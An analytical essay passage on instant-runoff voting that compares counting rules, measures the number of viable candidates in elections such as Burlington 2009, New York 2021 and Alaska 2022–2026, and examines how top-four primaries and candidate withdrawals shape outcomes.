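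**Most head-to-head wins**, which Holliday proposes, has no rounds and elects whoever wins the most one-to-one contests. If candidates tie for the most wins, the one with the narrowest defeat wins. In Minneapolis, each of the last three candidates had one win and one loss against the other two. Arab lost by 19 votes, Worlobah by 73 and Gordon by 225, so Arab would have won. Bottom-two runoff would also have elected Arab, whereas IRV elected Worlobah.

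Holliday's rule is easier to count in public than bottom-two runoff. Each polling place can publish its totals for every pair of candidates, and anyone can add them up. Bottom-two runoff also requires knowing which two candidates are last in each round, which depends on transfers across the whole electorate.

The two rules also respond differently to burying. In Alaska, 47,407 people ranked Peltola first and Begich second. If 20,000 of them had moved Palin above Begich, Palin would have beaten Begich head to head by 2,401 votes. Under bottom-two runoff, Begich would then have been eliminated and Peltola would have won, so the tactic would have worked.

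Under Holliday's rule, all three candidates would have had one win and one loss. Begich would still have won because his loss, by 2,401 votes, would have been smaller than Palin's (5,240) and Peltola's (8,408). If more than about 21,400 of Peltola's supporters had done the same, Begich's loss would have been larger than Palin's, and those supporters would have elected Palin, the candidate they liked least.

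Foley and Maskin also suggest sending three candidates to the general election and having voters choose between each pair instead of ranking all three. They think American voters are fixated on first choices, and voters would not mark a first choice on this ballot.

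## Are elections with more than four viable candidates rare, and why?

Five candidates stood for mayor of Burlington in 2009, but the Green won fewer than 72 votes. Dan Smith, the independent, took 14.5 per cent of first preferences and finished well behind the top three. The election therefore had three, four or five viable candidates, depending on how one counts. The number matters because IRV is guaranteed to elect the median candidate whenever plurality does, but only when there are at most four candidates.

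### Two ways of counting

One way to measure the number of viable candidates is to count those above a set share of first preferences. Burlington had four above 10 per cent. The threshold is arbitrary and can change the count. New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor had four candidates above 10 per cent and five above 5 per cent.

The other measure is the effective number of candidates, which gives more weight to larger shares. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed it in 1979 for counting political parties. If the candidates' shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the effective number is

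1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

The effective number of candidates is 1 divided by the sum of their squared vote shares. It is 3 when three candidates have equal shares, and adding a fourth with 1 per cent raises it only to about 3.06. In Burlington the squared shares added up to 0.265, so the effective number was 3.8.

The New York figures in the table come from the official count that *Simpler Than You Think* reproduces, and the 2026 Senate race figures from the 13 November count that Percival reports. The August 2022 figures leave out write-ins.

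| Election | Named candidates | Above 10% | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington mayor, 2009 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| New York mayor, Democratic primary, 2021 | 13 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Alaska, US Senate, November 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |

The two measures differ for New York because nine minor candidates shared about 16 per cent of the vote. If the top four had divided the whole vote in the same proportions, the effective number would have been 3.6.

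Both measures use only first preferences, and a centre candidate may have few of them. *Ranked-Choice Voting From a Partisan Perspective* (Santucci, 2020) gives an example with 100 voters in which two big parties have 47 and 46 first preferences. Two candidates from a small centre party have 4 and 3, too few to count as viable under any sensible threshold. IRV eliminates both centre candidates, and the larger party wins by 51 to 49. Yet on the same rankings, either centre candidate would beat the larger party by 53 to 47 and the other big party by 54 to 46.

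*Simpler Than You Think* measures viability by how many extra ballots a losing candidate would have needed to win. By that test, Nick Begich was slightly closer to victory in August 2022 than Sarah Palin, although IRV eliminated him first. He needed 5,164 more first preferences to pass Palin and win, while she needed 5,241 to beat Mary Peltola in the final round. Such reversals are uncommon. In 92 of the study's 106 single-winner elections from New York and Alaska, the order of elimination fully matched how close the candidates were to winning.

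### What the records show

If one candidate has a majority of first preferences, that candidate's squared share alone is more than a quarter. The effective number of candidates is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it must be below 4. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 182 American IRV elections and estimate that at least 100 others ended at the first count. If so, at least a third of the total had an effective number below 4.

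The other 182 are harder to classify, and they are not representative of American politics. According to Graham-Squire and McCune, 120 of them come from New York, San Francisco, Minneapolis and Oakland. Archives also tend to record who was on the ballot, which is a poor guide to who was viable. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023), for example, sorts 1,171 elections by their number of candidates, not counting write-ins. San Francisco's District 7 had seven named candidates in 2020, but the outcome depended on a close contest between three of them.

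Alaska's three statewide races in November 2026 each had four finalists but far fewer serious contenders. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang 2026), published by the campaign group FairVote, reports that in the US House race the Republican Nick Begich had 47.5 per cent of first preferences and the independent Bill Hill 41.7 per cent. The effective number of candidates was therefore between 2.4 and 2.5. In the race for governor, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won 51 per cent, so the effective number was at most 2.9, however the three Republicans divided the rest.

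Australian ballots are longer. In 2022, 1,203 candidates stood for the 151 seats in the House of Representatives, about eight per seat, but few could win. Even in Brisbane, one of the seats where IRV may have squeezed out the centre candidate that year, three parties took 92 per cent of first preferences, and the effective number of candidates was about 3.4.

### Where the field is crowded

The clearest exceptions are contests in which no party has chosen a single candidate beforehand. In 2010, more than 20 people stood for the open District 10 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, and none won much more than 12 per cent of first preferences. If no candidate has more than 12 per cent, the effective number of candidates must be above 8.

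New York's 2021 primary was also for an open office, and every candidate was a Democrat. Eric Adams led the first count with 30.7 per cent, followed by Maya Wiley with 21.4, Kathryn Garcia with 19.6 and Andrew Yang with 12.2. When Yang was eliminated, Garcia gained 43,298 of his votes to Wiley's 15,554 and overtook her, then lost to Adams by 50.4 to 49.6 per cent. Transfers can reorder the leading candidates late in a real count, as they do in the five-candidate examples. That did not produce a centre squeeze in New York. Graham-Squire and McCune studied 41 contests from the city, and none had a Condorcet winner who lost under IRV.

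Papua New Guinea has some of the most crowded elections in the world. It used plurality from 1977 to 2002, then switched to a form of IRV in which voters must rank three candidates. In 2012 it had about 31 candidates per seat, and the leader often had less than a fifth of first preferences, which puts the effective number of candidates above 5. But many voters support a candidate from their own clan or district, so a left–right line describes these contests poorly. They are exceptions to the claim that elections with more than four viable candidates are rare, but weak evidence about how often a fifth candidate causes the failure that the left–right model predicts.

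### Duverger, Cox and the effect of transfers

In 1951 the French political scientist Maurice Duverger gave two reasons why plurality elections tend to produce two main parties. A small party with thinly spread support wins few seats for its votes, and voters who notice this desert it for a party that can win.

In *Making Votes Count* (1997), Gary Cox used the second reason to derive a limit on the number of viable candidates. If a district elects M members by plurality and each voter has one vote, well-informed voters have reason to support at most M + 1 candidates, because a vote for anyone further behind cannot affect who takes the last seat. With one seat, the limit is two. A third candidate can keep supporters if voters can't tell who is second and who is third.

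Under IRV, voters have much less reason to desert a hopeless candidate, because their votes can still transfer to a strong one. Cox's limit of two viable candidates therefore does not apply. Voters may still want to abandon a favourite who would lose the final round, but the laboratory elections and Alaska's second vote in 2022 suggest that few do.

Duverger's first reason holds up better under instant-runoff voting, because each seat still has only one winner. In Australia's 2022 federal election, nearly a third of first preferences went to candidates outside Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition, but those two blocs won 135 of the 151 seats. Australians can support a minor party without wasting their vote, but the party still has to attract money and capable candidates when it has little chance of winning a seat. That difficulty probably limits the number of serious contenders more than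 tactical voting does.

### Parties, money and withdrawals

Parties have their own reason to run only one candidate. A party with two must rely on transfers between them, and some votes go elsewhere. In August 2022, only half of Nick Begich's supporters ranked his fellow Republican Palin second. Santucci calls the loss of votes to another party "vote leakage" and uses the term over-nomination for running more candidates than a party can elect. Over-nomination can still make sense when a party doesn't know which candidate is its strongest.

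A party can also try to limit the losses. In the 2026 race for governor, two of the three Republicans urged supporters to rank all three and leave out Kreiss-Tomkins. Huang reports that more than 67 per cent of voters who put a Republican first ranked a second candidate, compared with 25 per cent of those who put Kreiss-Tomkins first. About 7 per cent of those two Republicans' voters still ranked Kreiss-Tomkins above the leading Republican, Bernadette Wilson.

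Other Alaskan candidates withdrew, including Tom Begich, a Democrat and Nick Begich's uncle, who finished second to Kreiss-Tomkins in the primary for governor and then endorsed him. Tom Begich's campaign had raised more than $1.3 million but said continuing would take millions more, according to ABC News' *Democrats aim to unite behind one candidate in Alaska governor's race* (2026). Ranked ballots had removed much of the danger of splitting the Democratic vote, but the two campaigns would still have competed for the same donors and volunteers.

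Pressure from parties matters too. *Alaskans will decide fate of ranked choice voting system after chaotic end* (Bohrer, 2026) reports that John Williams, a Democrat, left the US House race after advancing from the primary with less than 3 per cent of the vote. He said Democrats had urged him to withdraw but denied that they had bullied him, and he blamed himself for not campaigning or raising money.

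These explanations are hard to separate, because a candidate who trails badly also struggles to raise money and faces pressure to drop out. They do fit the exceptions, since New York's primary came before the party had chosen a nominee and San Francisco's local elections have no party nominees.

### Does IRV attract more candidates?

More people might run under IRV if voters no longer fear wasting a vote. In New York's Democratic primary for mayor, Bill de Blasio faced four named rivals in 2017 under plurality, and 13 candidates ran in 2021 under IRV, but other changes could also explain the increase. De Blasio was the sitting mayor in 2017, whereas term limits kept him out of the 2021 race, and the city had also made its public funding of campaigns more generous.

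*Simpler Than You Think* finds that average winning margins fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska between 2020 and 2024. The study does not attribute these falls to IRV, since many other things changed. A smaller margin also does not require a larger field, because two evenly matched candidates can produce a very close result when the effective number of candidates is only 2.

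Across Papua New Guinea, about 26 candidates ran per seat in 2002, the last general election under plurality. After the voting rule changed, the average was about 25 in 2007 and about 31 in 2012. The fields were already very large, so the change had no obvious immediate effect.

New rules may also attract candidates who have no hope of winning. Nearly 50 people entered Alaska's 2022 special primary for the US House, the first under the new system, according to The Alaska Current's *Open primary repeal now narrowly failing in near-final vote tally* (2024). But the seat had not been open since 1973, which probably explains the large field better than ranked ballots do, particularly as primary voters could choose only one candidate.

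### Alaska's four finalists

In Alaska, all candidates for state or congressional office, whatever their party, enter a single primary in which each voter picks one. The top four advance to a general election under IRV. This limit of four has a large effect. In the 2026 primary for governor, 17 tickets stood, and the top two had 22.5 and 20.8 per cent in the unofficial count (Green 2026, *Tom Begich withdraws his campaign and endorses Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins*). Since no other ticket had more than the runner-up, the effective number of candidates was at least 4.9 in the primary, and it was below 3 by November.

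In Alaska, if a finalist withdraws early enough, the next candidate moves up. The independent Al Gross withdrew from the 2022 special election too late, so Tara Sweeney, a Republican who had finished fifth, did not get his place, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision. Sweeney finished fourth in the regular primary that summer but withdrew, and the Libertarian Chris Bye took her place on the November ballot.

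In 2024 Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican who had finished third in Alaska's US House primary, withdrew in favour of Nick Begich. The fourth-placed Republican, Matthew Salisbury, also withdrew. Their places went to John Wayne Howe of the Alaskan Independence Party and Eric Hafner, a Democrat serving a federal prison sentence. Begich then beat Peltola. There were still four finalists, but only two were serious candidates, down from three before Dahlstrom withdrew.

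Bohrer reports that at least five finalists withdrew from Alaska's three statewide races in 2026. *Many Alaska Candidates for Statewide Office Withdraw* (Winger, 2026) gives the deadline to withdraw as 31 August and notes that a Libertarian in the US House race was among the candidates who moved up to replace them. In the Senate race, Gerald Heikes replaced a Democrat who had finished fourth, although Peltola and Senator Dan S. Sullivan had together won 91 per cent of the primary vote.

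That race also had a second Dan Sullivan, a retired teacher. Percival cites a *New York Times* investigation that reported that operatives aligned with Peltola had helped recruit candidates to weaken the senator. Peltola denied involvement, and the teacher denied that his candidacy was illegitimate. IRV should make this tactic less effective, because a voter can rank one Sullivan first and the other second. When FairVote continued the count down to two candidates, 34 per cent of the teacher's ballots went to Peltola and 23 per cent to the senator. This suggests that most of his voters had not simply confused the two Sullivans, though some of the other 43 per cent may have done so and ranked nobody else.

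Peltola won just over half of first preferences, so the official count never reached those transfers.

Alaskans voted on 3 November 2026 to keep the whole system, rejecting repeal by 54 to 46 per cent with all votes counted, Huang reports. The previous repeal attempt, in 2024, failed by only 743 votes. Neither result reflects opinion of IRV alone, because the 2026 measure would also have restored party primaries and ended rules on disclosing political donations.

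### How a limit can remove the centre candidate

With exactly five candidates, a top-four primary eliminates the same person as the first round of IRV would, if people vote the same way. With more than five, the two can differ, because the primary removes several candidates at once without transferring any votes.

Suppose voters are evenly spread and six candidates enter the primary:

| Position | Primary vote (%) | Advances to a final four? |
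|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 24 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 16.5 | Yes |
| 0.48 | 10.5 | No |
| 0.54 | 10 | No |
| 0.68 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.86 | 23 | Yes |

The two centrists split the middle of the electorate and both are eliminated. In the general election, the candidate at 0.33 beats the one at 0.68 by 50.5 to 49.5. If all six had stood in a single IRV election, the candidate at 0.54 would have been eliminated first. Enough of those votes would have transferred to the candidate at 0.48 for that candidate to survive every later round and win by 67 to 33.

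Some reformers propose five finalists. Nevadans approved a top-five system in 2022 but rejected it in 2024, in the second vote their constitution required. Holliday writes that efforts to introduce four or five finalists have more momentum than other plans for ranked general elections in the United States.

In the example, a fifth place in the general election would let in the candidate at 0.48, who would win. But with five finalists, the four-candidate guarantee would no longer apply.

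### What a small number of viable candidates guarantees

The four-candidate guarantee depends on the total number of candidates, including those who are not viable. In an earlier example, a fifth candidate with 1 per cent of first preferences was enough to break it. The guarantee therefore does not cover most Australian House contests, even where only two or three candidates can win. It also did not cover Burlington's 2009 election, because a Green candidate with almost no votes was on the ballot.

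Having few viable candidates also helps, because removing the minor candidates does not change the IRV winner if together they have fewer first preferences than the weakest remaining candidate. Smith, the Green candidate and the write-ins had 1,378 votes in total in Burlington, against 2,063 for Andy Montroll, who was third. The result was therefore the same as in a three-way race between Montroll, Bob Kiss and Kurt Wright on the same ballots. In Alaska's 2026 US House race, all the candidates except Nick Begich and Hill had under 11 per cent between them, so the contest reduces to those two.

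New York's primary is harder to simplify. The candidates below Yang and the write-ins together had 151,908 first preferences, more than Yang's 115,130. The condition also fails at every other point in the list, except that the write-ins can be set aside. We therefore cannot tell from the first count alone whether the minor candidates changed the result.

Even where the condition holds, it does nothing for a centre candidate caught between two strong rivals, as Montroll was in Burlington.
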